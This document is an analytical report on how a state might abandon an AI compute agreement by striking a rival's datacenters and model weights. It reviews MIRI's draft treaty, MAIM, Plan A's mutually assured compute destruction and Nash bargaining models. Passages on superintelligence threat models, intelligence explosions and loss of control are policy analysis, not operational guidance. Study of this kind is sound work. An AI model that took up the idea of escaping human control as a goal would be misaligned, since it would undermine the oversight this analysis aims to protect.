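# Breaking an AI compute agreement by force: strikes on datacenters and stored model weights as a bargaining move

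## What an AI compute agreement limits and how a party can leave it

An AI compute agreement is a deal between states to limit the development of artificial intelligence by capping, locating and monitoring computing power. "Compute" means the specialised chips on which developers train and run AI models, and the datacenters that house the chips. No governments have signed such an agreement, but researchers have drafted some, with the United States and China as the first parties. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a full treaty text in fifteen articles, with a commentary on each. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose staff think that building superhuman AI with present methods would most likely end in catastrophe.

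States sometimes leave arms control agreements. A party leaving a compute agreement could also destroy many of the other side's datacenters and stored models, then offer to bargain again when the other side has fewer of both to rely on if talks fail.

Talks between Washington and Beijing are far from a compute limit. In September 2026 the two governments announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). In November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that no written statement from the meeting mentioned that agreement. Neither step caps compute, and days before the November meeting the US Commerce Department tightened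 its restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

### Compute, model weights and algorithms

Training an AI model takes a very large number of arithmetic operations, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Training produces the model weights, the billions of numbers that make up the finished model. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips can run the model without repeating the training. Algorithms are the methods of training and running models, and they determine how much capability a developer gets from a given amount of compute.

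Chips are physical objects, so a state can count them, lock them in a building, switch them off or blow them up. A state that loses its chips has to wait for factories to make more.

Weights are a file, and any copy works as well as the original. Scher and colleagues estimated that between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. Developers had openly released the weights of many of them, so the drafters accepted that no treaty could stop people from using those models and tried only to stop large-scale further training. But running a model takes chips, so a state that kept its weights and lost its datacenters would be unable to run its models on any large scale.

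Knowledge of algorithms is in publications, code and researchers' heads. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier work. Bombing a datacenter doesn't remove what these people know. Better algorithms also make any fixed limit on compute less effective over time. On the historical trend cited in the draft's commentary, the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. After three years, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would achieve what took 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP at the start. Some advances are much larger than the average. The transformer, the design behind current language models, cut the compute requirement by a factor of about seven, or roughly two years' worth of the trend. The draft therefore restricts some AI research as well as hardware. A party that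 continued that research in secret would need fewer chips when it broke the agreement.

Drafters concentrate on chips because chips are the easiest of these assets to find and count. Nvidia designs most AI chips. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips, and probably only two or three of its plants can run the process behind most AI chips. One Dutch company, ASML, builds the lithography machines those plants depend on, and two or three firms supply most of the memory the chips need. China is building its own supply chain, which would complicate monitoring, but Scher and colleagues still think that inspectors could watch production and that a state would struggle to copy the whole chain in secret.

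Large datacenters are also hard to hide because of their physical size and power use. Scher and colleagues measure them in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip. They consider a datacenter with 100,000 H100-equivalents easy to find, and think intelligence services could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect datacenters below 100 to be quite difficult to find. These are the drafters' judgements, and nobody has tested them against a state trying to hide its chips.

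In *Proving the Negative*, Mark Daley (2026), an AI researcher at Western University in Canada, accepts that monitoring training compute is workable for now but doubts that it will remain so. He points out that developers can now improve a model's results by giving it more compute while it runs, with no new training run for an inspector to detect. He also worries about espionage. The same cluster may serve commercial customers, intelligence analysts and the armed forces, and an inspector who checks its chips, network and workload also learns how fast the host state can mobilise compute and where its bottlenecks are. That knowledge would be useful to a government planning an attack. Each side therefore has a reason to restrict the access it demands from the other, which leaves both more likely to suspect hidden violations and less able to rule them out.

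### The terms of MIRI's draft

The draft gives authority to an Executive Council that decides by consensus. At first its only members are the United States and China. A technical body under the Council runs the monitoring.

Under the agreement, a developer that wanted to use more than 10²² FLOP in one training run would have to report the run in advance, hand over its code, give access to its data, and obtain written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. The agreement would ban runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, as well as further training above 10²³ FLOP on any model that already existed when it took effect. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train its V3 model, so the ceiling is below what developers near the frontier were already using in 2025.

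A separate hardware limit would require any cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, to be in a declared and monitored facility. Scher and colleagues chose this threshold to fit the training limits. An H100 performs about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second in the 8-bit number format that developers can use for training. Sixteen of them running at half their maximum speed perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ per second, so an undeclared cluster of that size would need 7.3 days to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. But a state that stopped complying at its declared sites could pass 10²⁴ FLOP in less than three hours with 100,000 H100s running at the same efficiency.

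Each state would have 120 days to move its larger clusters into declared facilities and submit a register of their location, type, quantity and, where available, serial numbers. It would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. Broken chips, surplus chips and chips held unused in a protected reserve would all count as working chips until officials certified their destruction.

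Inspectors would work at the declared sites continuously, with tamper-proof cameras and measurements of power use and network traffic. The draft also includes plans for mechanisms on the chips themselves, including some that would let the Council switch off chips whose use it could not verify. For challenge inspections of suspicious sites elsewhere, the host must open the site within 24 hours of the Council's call, up to 20 times a year. But these inspections need the Council's consensus, so either Washington or Beijing could block one on its own territory. To make up for this in part, the draft lets both governments keep using satellites and other intelligence methods and forbids each to obstruct the other's.

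According to MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement, a state accused by another party has five days to respond to an inquiry. If the Council confirms a violation, it can demand extra monitoring or the surrender of AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend "Protective Actions" under Article XII. These range from trade restrictions and visa bans to, as a last resort, targeted cyber or military operations against a state or group trying to build superintelligence. A state may use force only in an emergency or after exhausting the alternatives. It must limit collateral harm, explain its reasons publicly and stop once the dangerous activity stops. The Council reviews whether the action was necessary and proportionate.

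These safeguards look weak between two equal powers. The Council decides by consensus and its founding members are the two states most likely to be in dispute, so a violator would help judge its own case. Article XII could also supply a pretext for an attack, because Article II presumes that unauthorised AI development above the treaty's limits aims at superintelligence. A government that wanted to destroy its rival's datacenters for advantage could allege one illegal training run and call its attack enforcement. The review would take place after the datacenters had been destroyed.

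Withdrawal takes 12 months' notice under Article XV. During that year, the Council and the technical body may act to ensure that the departing state does not keep the capacity to pursue superintelligence, and the state must cooperate. Before any withdrawal, Article VI allows the Council to cap yearly AI chip production so that no party can build up a stock that would shorten its path to superintelligence after it leaves. A state that followed these rules would regain its freedom of action but have much less capacity to pursue superintelligence, which makes lawful exit unattractive to a government that wants to leave in order to get ahead.

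### Withdrawal, cheating and breakout

Lawful withdrawal gives the other side time to prepare. On 13 December 2001 the United States notified Russia that it would leave the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which restricted defences against ballistic missiles. The treaty required six months' notice, so the withdrawal took effect in June 2002. Russia objected, but it could adjust its forces and commitments in the meantime.

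A party that cheats in secret formally remains in the agreement. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, then expanded a hidden programme to develop the weapons it had renounced. Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992. The convention has never had a standing verification system. Daley attributes this partly to ordinary politics, such as disputes over commercial secrets and export controls, and partly to the technology, since the same fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or biological agents. Large AI datacenters are easier to recognise than biological weapons facilities, so a party cheating on a compute agreement would more plausibly rely on small undeclared clusters or forbidden research. It would gain its advantage slowly, for as long as the cheating went unnoticed.

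A party that breaks out openly does not need to be so patient. Scher and colleagues use "breakout" for an attempt to build superintelligence before anyone can stop it. More broadly, it means leaving or violating an agreement to gain an advantage before the other parties can respond. On 7 March 1936 Germany sent troops into the Rhineland, which the treaties of Versailles and Locarno had closed to its army. On the same day Hitler offered France and Belgium a 25-year non-aggression pact and talks on a new demilitarised zone on both sides of the border. He openly broke the old settlement and proposed a new one from the position the breach had given him. Germany destroyed nothing that belonged to France, however, whereas the attacker in a compute breakout accompanied by force would improve its position mainly by making the other side's worse.

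The rest of this report covers open breakout accompanied by force and followed by an offer of new talks. In practice, this may overlap with the other ways of leaving. A state could cheat for years to build up hidden compute and then strike, or it could give lawful notice and attack before the 12 months were over. The notice period is also dangerous for the departing state, because the state that stays in the agreement knows its rival is leaving and may decide to act first.

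A government's temptation to break out would depend a good deal on how decisive it thinks a small lead in AI would be. Daley argues that reciprocal monitoring makes sense for states that do not expect a small, temporary lead to become a lasting monopoly. If a government came to believe that a few months' lead would settle the competition permanently, it would have more reason to leave the agreement and hurry. New results in AI research could change that belief quickly, without any change in the treaty's limits.

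How much warning the other side gets also depends on the design of the agreement. Scher and colleagues considered requiring states to scrap existing chips and the factories that make them. A state that wanted to break out would then have to rebuild the industry first, which might take a decade or more and would be conspicuous. They decided against it because the world would lose the benefits of the AI systems it already has, and they rely on strong monitoring and the will to enforce the rules to make up for the shorter warning. Monitoring cannot fully make up for it. Daley notes that a system that detects an illegal run only after the developer has trained and copied the model supplies "information, not a warning". An open attack would be obvious, but by the time the victim knew the agreement was over, it might already have lost the datacenters it had meant to use to respond.

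Scher and colleagues see an advantage in gathering the chips into known sites, where they are easier to watch and, if necessary, disable, because a state that expects to lose its datacenters if it breaks the rules has less reason to break them. But those datacenters are equally exposed to a state that attacks in order to break the agreement. Plan A, a proposal that the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, deliberately makes this exposure mutual and calls the arrangement mutually assured compute destruction (MACD).

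## Agreements that keep each side's datacenters open to destruction

MACD builds on the older idea that rival states can already wreck each other's AI projects and that knowing this restrains them. In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, called this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). The name comes from mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which each side could still destroy the other after being attacked first.

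Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that a government would want to stop a rival that was close to superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at almost every kind of mental work. The government would fear that the rival could use such a system to dominate everyone else, or lose control of it and cause damage that could reach every country. They think the government could stop the project, because a large AI project is hard to keep secret and fairly easy to sabotage. A state that expects sabotage has less reason to try for dominance. They claim that the leading AI powers are already in this position.

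"Superintelligence Strategy" describes a series of increasingly severe responses to a rival's AI project. The first are espionage, which tells a government what its rival is building, and covert sabotage, which degrades a training run without making the attacker obvious. Open cyberattacks come next, followed by physical attacks on datacenters, though the paper says it would probably be unnecessary to go that far. If the project still continued, a government could threaten assets unrelated to AI, but by then the dispute would be close to general war. To prevent such escalation, the paper recommends that governments make clear in advance which actions would bring which response. It also recommends building datacenters away from cities, so that an attack on one would kill few people. But a government might be more willing to bomb a datacenter in a desert than one in a suburb.

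MAIM needs no treaty. Each government relies on its own spies and weapons and has to guess how far the other's project has got. Under Plan A, the two governments would instead agree to make their datacenters vulnerable. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, by thezvi, describes this arrangement, MACD, as a version of MAIM. But MACD would destroy all the compute a country had built since the deal began, whereas a MAIM attack is meant to stop one dangerous project.

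### How Plan A exposes the datacenters

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit known for its 2025 forecast AI 2027, released Plan A on 9 July 2026 (Axios, *First look*, 2026). In the scenario, the United States and China make a deal in 2029 and delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. *AI 2040*, the project's post announcing the plan, calls it a recommendation, not a prediction.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by a writer who contributed to the project, describes how the deal would begin with an inventory of chips. The two governments would order chip designers and factories to supply only licensed customers, and would send inspectors to check. They would trace existing chips through sales records, which the AI Futures Project thinks would account for 98.5 percent of them. They would move these chips to licensed datacenters, or "whitesites", where each side's auditors could monitor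 the other's activity. The project estimates that a state secretly using the missing 1.5 percent would need more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage.

Up to this point the plan resembles MIRI's draft treaty, with its declared facilities and resident inspectors. But Plan A would have the participants go on building datacenters, and MACD, which covers datacenters built after the deal, is meant to address the danger this creates. In *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an 80,000 Hours interview recorded in July 2026, project leader Daniel Kokotajlo describes several ways the deal could end. One state might do something dangerous and ignore all protests, stop letting others see into its datacenters, or go to war over something unrelated, such as Taiwan. In any of these cases, he wants each side to be able to destroy the other's new datacenters with little bloodshed.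 He suggests two methods and recommends using both.

One method is to lock the chips so that American chips need encrypted "continue" messages from China to keep working, and Chinese chips need them from the United States. Either country could then shut down the other's datacenters by withholding the messages, without a military attack. A short interval between messages would stop a violator quickly, but a brief communications fault could also shut down datacenters on which much of the economy depended.

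Governments may not trust a lock that a clever opponent could bypass, so the other method relies on where the datacenters are built. The United States would build its new datacenters in Mongolia, next to China, and China would build its own in Canada, next to the United States. If the deal collapsed, each power could send troops to seize the datacenters near its border. Kokotajlo expects that the staff would destroy the chips before the troops arrived, to keep the other side from getting them. Both sides would lose those chips without anyone firing missiles at Northern Virginia, where many American datacenters stand close to Washington.

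*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the plan's authors, gives the reasons for placing the datacenters near the opponent. If they were far away, the two sides might fight over them, or the owner might manage to keep them. Both sides might also decide that destroying them was too much trouble and start racing with all that compute intact. The piece considers all of these outcomes worse than having a site that its owner can't defend and will destroy before leaving. After the destruction, each side would fall back on smaller stores of chips that the deal had set aside in proportion to the balance of power before the deal.

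Destroying datacenters would not be enough if the other side could quickly replace them. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* explains that a state that kept its chip factories could rebuild its compute, and a state with billions of robots could rebuild the factories. Plan A therefore confines the factories and robots to special economic zones, which each side leaves open to destruction by the other. Forethought, a research organisation broadly sympathetic to the plan, concludes that carrying out MACD in full would mean destroying most of the physical economy. By 2036 or 2037 in the scenario, this would destroy the source of most people's income, because only 8 percent of Americans have paid work and the public lives largely on a dividend from AI-driven growth.

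### Why the authors let compute accumulate

The plan calls for building more datacenters, even while leaving them open to attack, so that AI can become more capable during the slowdown, partly to help with safety research. The improvement would preferably come from more chips rather than better algorithms, which could leak to a secret project. Spare compute would also cover the "safety tax," the extra compute that a safer but less efficient method needs. Kokotajlo's example is a model that reasons in readable text, which people can check, instead of in internal signals that they can't. If the readable version needed ten times the compute, a country still building datacenters could supply it within a year or two.

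Kokotajlo also prefers chips because states can't uninvent an algorithm.

The drawback is that if the deal failed, AI systems with enough compute could take over the work of improving AI, with each improvement speeding up the next. Researchers call this an intelligence explosion. Plan A calls the accumulated compute "dry tinder" because it would make such an explosion faster.

Forethought calculates how much faster, using figures from the AI Futures Project's own supplement. From 2030 to 2033, the compute stock grows by about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year, or fivefold, multiplying the stock by 126 over the three years, which Forethought rounds to 100. The stock then grows at the same rate for one more year and by 0.1 to 0.3 orders of magnitude a year for the next six. Using the middle of that range, growth over these seven years totals 0.7 + 6 × 0.2 = 1.9 orders of magnitude, or roughly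 another factor of 100. The world would therefore have about 10,000 times as much compute in 2040 as in 2030.

The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase in compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. Two such increases would make it about 25 times faster, and four would make it about 625 times faster. The table applies this estimate to an explosion that would have taken a year in 2030. For comparison, the last column assumes that a tenfold increase only doubles the speed.

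| When the deal collapses | Compute relative to 2030 | Duration at 5× per tenfold increase | Duration at 2× per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 1 | 1 year | 1 year |
| Start of 2033 | 100 | 15 days | 3 months |
| 2040 | 10,000 | 14 hours | 23 days |

Nobody has observed an intelligence explosion, so the factor of five is a guess, and the results depend heavily on it. They also depend on the growth rate, and across the supplement's range for the slower years, the 2040 figure of 14 hours could be anywhere from about 5 to 37 hours. In the interview, Kokotajlo makes a less extreme rough guess that a state one year from superintelligence in 2029 might be a month away in 2033. But even with the slower assumption in the last column, other governments would have only about three weeks to respond to a collapse in 2040.

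Under the deal, companies would publish their new algorithms, and a consortium of participating countries would decide which were too dangerous to use. A state that left the deal could start using all the banned algorithms at once, which would add to the danger. More companies and countries would also have enough compute for an intelligence explosion of their own, so a government would have more rivals to worry about.

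How much this counts against the plan depends on what would have happened without it. Forethought points out that someone who already expects an intelligence explosion to kill everyone loses little if it happens faster. But if a shortage of compute would otherwise have prevented an explosion that carried a 10 percent risk of extinction, the build-up would create that risk.

MACD is supposed to remove the accumulated compute in time. Forethought writes as though nearly all American datacenters would be in Mongolia, but the plan would put only new ones there. If the stock of compute grows a hundredfold by 2033, as projected, 99 percent of it will be new, so the difference will soon be small.

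Forethought leans towards having governments freeze the hardware and let software improve slowly instead. It argues that adding compute later would be easy, while persuading countries to destroy datacenters they had already built would be very hard. Kokotajlo calls this a reasonable alternative. In the comments on the AI Futures Project's announcement, a contributor to the scenario also favours restricting compute, and guesses that this could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. A freeze would leave an attacker with fewer datacenters to destroy. As algorithms improved, it would also make each surviving or hidden chip more valuable.

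### How a violator could use the same mechanisms

Like the declared sites in MIRI's draft, these mechanisms would help an attacker. China could stop sending "continue" messages, or send troops into Mongolia, whether or not the United States had broken the deal. A government planning such a strike would not have to build the means in secret, because the agreement would have required both sides to maintain them.

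Forethought mentions a strike of this kind in a footnote on how a state might break an agreement. The state would first undermine the monitoring and start a secret intelligence explosion, copying the results out of its datacenters as it went. Meanwhile, it would prepare to defend those datacenters for as long as possible and to destroy the other side's as soon as anyone noticed the violation. The strike would keep the victim from catching up while the violator secured its lead. A state could also strike without any secret project, to weaken its rival before new talks.

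Kokotajlo wants destroying a rival's compute to be "a very costly action for the person who presses it", so that governments do not do it lightly or threaten it over a tariff. A state that destroyed its rival's datacenters would have to assume that it would lose its own.

A state that could block the retaliation, however, would avoid most of that loss. Forethought warns that a violator might secretly disable the locks on its own chips or have troops ready to fly in and defend its foreign sites. It suggests barring each country from keeping any military presence near its own datacenters or the countries that host them. This would help against an airlift but wouldn't prevent tampering with the chips.

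An attacker might also accept retaliation because it would suffer less than its rival. The discussion beneath the critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* raises this possibility. If China's economy depended less on AI chips than America's, China could gain relative to the United States by triggering the destruction of both sides' compute. Suppose the two economies are the same size, and the attacker gets a fifth of its output from the exposed datacenters while its rival gets half. If both lose those datacenters, their economies shrink to 80 and 50 percent of their former size. The attacker is poorer, but its economy is now 1.6 times the size of its rival's. The critic argues that American politicians who foresaw this would oppose signing the agreement.

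Seizure could be more attractive still, especially if both of Kokotajlo's methods are used together. American chips in Mongolia would run only with codes from China. If Chinese troops captured the chips before the staff could destroy them, China would have both the chips and the codes, and would gain compute just as the United States lost it. The same would apply to Chinese chips that American troops captured in Canada. Designers could reduce the danger by making each chip require a code from its owner as well, but the outcome would still depend on the staff destroying the chips in time. *Five counterintuitive insights from plan a* acknowledges that the downsides stay small only "as long as the scorched-earth measures are robust".

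Threats are part of the plan even when nobody attacks. In the scenario, a dispute begins in 2031 after a Chinese company makes progress on AI that keeps learning while in use. American regulators consider this dangerous, but Chinese regulators don't. The American president calls Xi Jinping: "They bargain and threaten. They yell at each other." Xi agrees to a ban if the United States accepts one too. In general, the authors expect countries to ban whatever a majority of them considers unsafe, with each country's view weighted by its bargaining power.

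The critic objects that international agreements usually give states a procedure for settling disputes, such as the World Trade Organization's dispute system, so that they don't have to rely on raw power. Without such a procedure, leaders would have no definite step to take between arguing and destroying both sides' datacenters. A member of the Plan A team replies that the team debated how much structure to impose, that even this loose arrangement would be better than the present situation, and that they would welcome a better design. The reply is fair as a comparison with having no deal. But if bargaining power decides what the deal permits, a state that could better survive the loss of its datacenters would have an advantage in every dispute. It might also conclude that it would get more by destroying both sides' datacenters and then renegotiating than it had by threatening to.

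### Whether exposure makes the deal stable

Plan A doesn't assume that its deal would last. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* cites a colleague's estimate of about a 50 percent chance that an international slowdown would break down or seriously degrade within ten years. At a constant rate, that is nearly 7 percent a year. The paper rates this a bigger risk than secret projects.

Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that deliberate vulnerability could cause a breakdown. A state might be tempted to attack first or to seize the datacenters, or it might destroy them because of a false alarm. He contrasts the datacenters with nuclear forces that can survive an attack and strike back. The datacenters would be valuable hostages, and a government that feared losing them would feel pressure to use them while it still could.

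Nuclear deterrence has long left cities exposed while protecting the weapons needed to retaliate. Under MACD, the datacenters take the place of the cities. A state that lost its datacenters in a surprise attack could still retaliate by withholding the messages that keep its rival's chips running, so in this respect MACD is more stable than Friedman suggests. It becomes less stable if the armed forces and the systems that control the messages come to run on the exposed datacenters, because an attack would then also destroy part of the means of retaliation.

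The pressure to use datacenters before losing them, which worries Friedman, also grows with time. If an intelligence explosion would take a year in 2030, a government that expected an attack within days could do little with the compute it was about to lose. By 2040, on Forethought's figures, it could try to complete an intelligence explosion in less than a day. A government that knew its rival could do the same would have a reason to start first, or to destroy the rival's datacenters on weak evidence.

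Kokotajlo replies to such concerns mainly by arguing that having no deal would be worse. He expects that without one, countries would race to superintelligence within a few years, with less time to study the dangers and less knowledge of what others are doing. Under Plan A, a government that thought a rival was about to disempower it could at least stop the rival without bombing the rival's home territory. He hopes that destroying datacenters would then avert a world war instead of starting one. But the lower risk of war also makes an opportunistic strike less risky for the attacker. Forethought raises the related concern that fear of losing its own datacenters might deter a state from punishing a violation at all.

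### The host countries and other powers

Friedman also objects that the plan treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient pieces of land, although both have governments with their own interests. This matters if troops annex the datacenters, as Kokotajlo describes, because China would have to send soldiers into Mongolia, and the United States would have to send them into Canada, its NATO ally. For the host, this would be an invasion or something close to it, even if the foreign staff wrecked their chips and left without a fight.

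Kokotajlo says other countries could take their place if these two refused, and he thinks many would be glad to volunteer. Mongolia has no AI industry, and in return for hosting it could ask for money, access to information from the datacenters, or a share of ownership. Having the datacenters on its soil would also give it the power to destroy them. This would increase its bargaining power, but the two main powers would no longer control when the destruction began. A host might threaten the datacenters in a dispute of its own, or help one power seize them from the other.

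Putting American datacenters in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada would leave the United States more exposed than China. Mongolia borders only Russia and China, so the United States would need the consent of one of them to bring in equipment or staff, while China could supply its datacenters in Canada by sea. China could therefore slow American construction even in an ordinary dispute. Kokotajlo concedes that many Americans would want the datacenters at home. He proposes both locks on chips and a physical arrangement, partly because others he has heard from distrust the locks and prefer the physical arrangement.

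A third AI power would make the arrangement even harder. Forethought gives the example of Europe catching up with the leaders and placing some datacenters within reach of the United States and others within reach of China. The United States could then no longer destroy all of Europe's compute by itself. It would have to trust China to destroy the rest, and China and Europe could instead break the deal together. Kokotajlo expects difficult negotiations over which states could destroy which datacenters, and thinks it "very plausible" that these disagreements would prevent a good deal.

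## How a strike changes the bargain that follows

A party to a negotiation compares the offer with what it expects to have if the talks fail. The better a state would do without an agreement, the better the terms it can hold out for. Bargaining theorists call the outcome without an agreement the disagreement point. A party's fallback value is what it would get at that point.

If two states failed to renegotiate a compute agreement, they would usually end up in an AI race without limits, each with the chips and model weights it still had. Destroying datacenters would therefore lower the victim's fallback value. It would probably lower the attacker's too, through retaliation, lost trade or damage to suppliers that both states use. But the attacker could still get better terms than before if the victim's fallback value fell further, because the terms depend on the gap between the two values.

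### How fallback values determine the terms

The standard theory comes from *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), in which the mathematician John Nash asked what deal two people would make if both could gain by cooperating. He assumed that they were highly rational, equally skilled at bargaining and fully informed about each other's preferences. He then listed conditions for a reasonable outcome. The two people shouldn't settle for a deal if another would make both of them better off. If their positions are symmetrical, they should gain equally. And if they would pick a deal from a list, they should still pick it after some of the other deals are removed.

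Nash proved that the only deal that meets these conditions is the one that maximises the product of the two people's gains. Each person's gain is the value of the deal to them minus their fallback value.

Suppose a leader with more compute and a rival with less are dividing a prize worth S. The leader's fallback value is l and the rival's is r. If the rival gets x, the leader gets S − x, and the product of their gains is (x − r)(S − x − l). The two gains always add up to S − l − r, so their product is largest when they are equal. Setting x − r equal to S − x − l gives the rival's share:

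x = S/2 + (r − l)/2

Each side thus receives its fallback value plus half of the surplus from agreeing, S − l − r. If the rival's strike lowers the victim's fallback value, l, by 20 and the rival's own, r, by 10, the rival's share rises by half the difference, or 5. A strike improves the attacker's share whenever it lowers the victim's fallback value by more than the attacker's own, even though both sides would then do worse without a deal.

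The formula assumes that the parties can transfer value in small amounts and measure it on the same scale, as they can with money. Governments negotiating over chip quotas, inspections and trade restrictions have no such common currency, so the formula only approximates their bargaining.

Nash's 1950 theory also excluded attacks, because he assumed that neither person could affect the other's well-being without the other's consent. Nash's *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953) extended the theory to cases where threats matter. Each party first chooses what it will do if there is no agreement, and these choices determine the fallback values from which the two bargain. When the prize is divisible, a party does best with the threat that most improves its fallback value relative to its opponent's, even if carrying it out would hurt both.

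### A worked example

Suppose a compute agreement is worth 100 in total. In an unrestricted race, the leader would expect to get 40 and the rival 10, and the other 50 would be lost to duplicated effort, accidents and the risk of war. Under the formula, the agreement gives the leader 65 and the rival 35. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured such values for real states.

The rival now leaves the agreement and destroys many of the leader's datacenters and stored models. The leader's fallback value falls from 40 to 15. The rival also suffers some damage, which lowers its own fallback value from 10 to 5. When they bargain again, the rival gets 50 + (5 − 15)/2 = 45, which is 10 more than before the strike, although it would now do worse than before if the talks failed.

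The rival also suffers military losses, sanctions and other harm from the attack that it would not recover under any new agreement. If these come to 8, its net gain is only 2. The table compares this result with those of a failed strike and of a successful strike that reduces the prize.

| Outcome | Prize | Leader's fallback | Rival's fallback | Leader's share | Rival's share | Rival's share minus cost of strike |
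|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No strike | 100 | 40 | 10 | 65 | 35 | 35 |
| Successful strike | 100 | 15 | 5 | 55 | 45 | 37 |
| Failed strike | 100 | 40 | 10 | 65 | 35 | 27 |
| Successful strike, smaller prize | 80 | 15 | 5 | 45 | 35 | 27 |

If a strike fails, neither fallback value changes, but the rival still loses 8. If the probability of success is p, the expected net gain is 10p − 8, so the rival needs a better than 80 percent chance to gain from striking. Those odds are hard to reach in an attack on many sites at once, but an optimistic general could easily persuade a government that the plan had them.

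Damage to the prize matters just as much. The prize is the future benefits of AI, and a war could destroy chip factories, power supplies and trade that both states depend on. If the prize shrinks from 100 to 80, the rival's share is 40 + (5 − 15)/2 = 35, the same as before the strike, and after costs it is 8 worse off. The rival bears half of any reduction in the prize, so a reduction of only 4 would cancel its net gain of 2.

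The example also assumes that the leader makes a new agreement. A government that had just lost its datacenters might refuse to reward the attacker, even if refusing left it worse off. The rival would then get only its fallback value of 5. If the strike is certain to work but a new agreement follows only with probability q, the rival expects 45q + 5(1 − q) − 8, which exceeds 35 only if q is above 95 percent. A new deal is unlikely to be that certain when the attacker has just bombed the other country, so the strike is a poor bet.

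Even a victim that negotiated might bargain harder than before. Nash assumes equal skill, so each side gets half the surplus, which after the strike is 100 − 15 − 5 = 80. If the leader conceded only 40 percent of it, the rival would get 5 + 32 = 37 before costs and 29 after them. Similarly, if retaliation reduced the rival's fallback value from 5 to 0, the rival's share would be 42.5, and the gain of 7.5 would no longer cover the cost of 8.

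In this model, the state with the lower fallback value, here the rival, has the stronger motive to strike because it can reduce its opponent's fallback value by more. If fallback values can't go below zero, the leader could lower the rival's by at most 10, which would add 5 to its own share. The rival could in principle lower the leader's by 40 and gain 20.

The bargain depends on the compute that the leader would have if talks failed, which may differ from what it has now. Under Plan A's MACD arrangement, both states would expect to lose their exposed datacenters if the deal collapsed, so their fallback values would already exclude those datacenters and depend on whatever protected reserves they had kept. Destroying the leader's exposed datacenters would therefore barely change the bargain. The rival would gain mainly by saving its own, which would raise r. If r rose from 5 to 15 while l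 stayed at 15, the rival's share would rise from 45 to 50, and that gain of 5 would not make up for a loss of 8 from striking. MACD thus weakens the motive for a bargaining strike as long as neither side thinks it can escape the destruction.

### When a fallback only sets a minimum

A state's alternative to an agreement doesn't always affect the terms. *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) models negotiations in which two parties take turns making offers. The parties want to settle because they are impatient in one version, and because they fear the talks will break down in the other. As the pressure to settle becomes very small, the outcome in both versions approaches Nash's solution, provided the analyst uses the right disagreement point.

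When the danger is that talks will break down, the disagreement point is what the parties would get after a breakdown, but when they are merely impatient, it is what they get while they keep negotiating. An outside option is what a party could get only by choosing to walk out. The party will reject any offer worse than its outside option, but the option doesn't otherwise improve its terms.

In *An outside option experiment* (1989), Binmore, Shaked and Sutton criticised economists for routinely treating outside options as disagreement points. They predicted that an outside option affects the deal only if a bargainer would actually leave to take it, and in their experiment this prediction performed well against the conventional method. The subjects were not governments deciding whether to go to war, but the result shows that the distinction between outside options and disagreement points can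 matter in practice.

The worked example comes out very differently if neither state gets anything while the talks continue and each must walk out to obtain its fallback value of 40 or 10. Equally patient bargainers would then split the prize 50–50, because both would get more than they could by leaving. They would still split it 50–50 after the strike, when the fallback values are 15 and 5, so the rival would have put 8 into the strike without improving its share.

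A strike would help the rival in this case only if the leader's outside option were worth more than half the prize. If the prize were 100 and the leader could get 60 by leaving, the rival would have to concede 60 and keep 40. Reducing the leader's option to 50 would raise the rival's share to 50, but further destruction would not raise it any more.

After a compute agreement collapsed, what each state could expect without a new one would probably shift the terms of the next deal as well as set the minimum each would accept. Both states could keep developing AI while their diplomats talked, so the compute they had left would affect what they got during the negotiations. The talks could also end without either side walking out, if one gained a decisive lead or the fighting spread. But if both states kept their chips switched off until they reached a new agreement or one formally gave up on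 the talks, the attacker would gain much less from the strike. A rule requiring such a freeze would therefore reduce the incentive to attack, but it would depend on the cooperation of a state that had just broken the previous rules.

### Threatening a strike instead of carrying it out

In the worked example, a successful strike uses up 8, leaving the rival with 37 and the leader with 55, or 92 together. Without an attack, any deal that gave the rival between 37 and 45 would leave both better off than the strike does. The leader could avoid losing 10 by conceding slightly more than 2.

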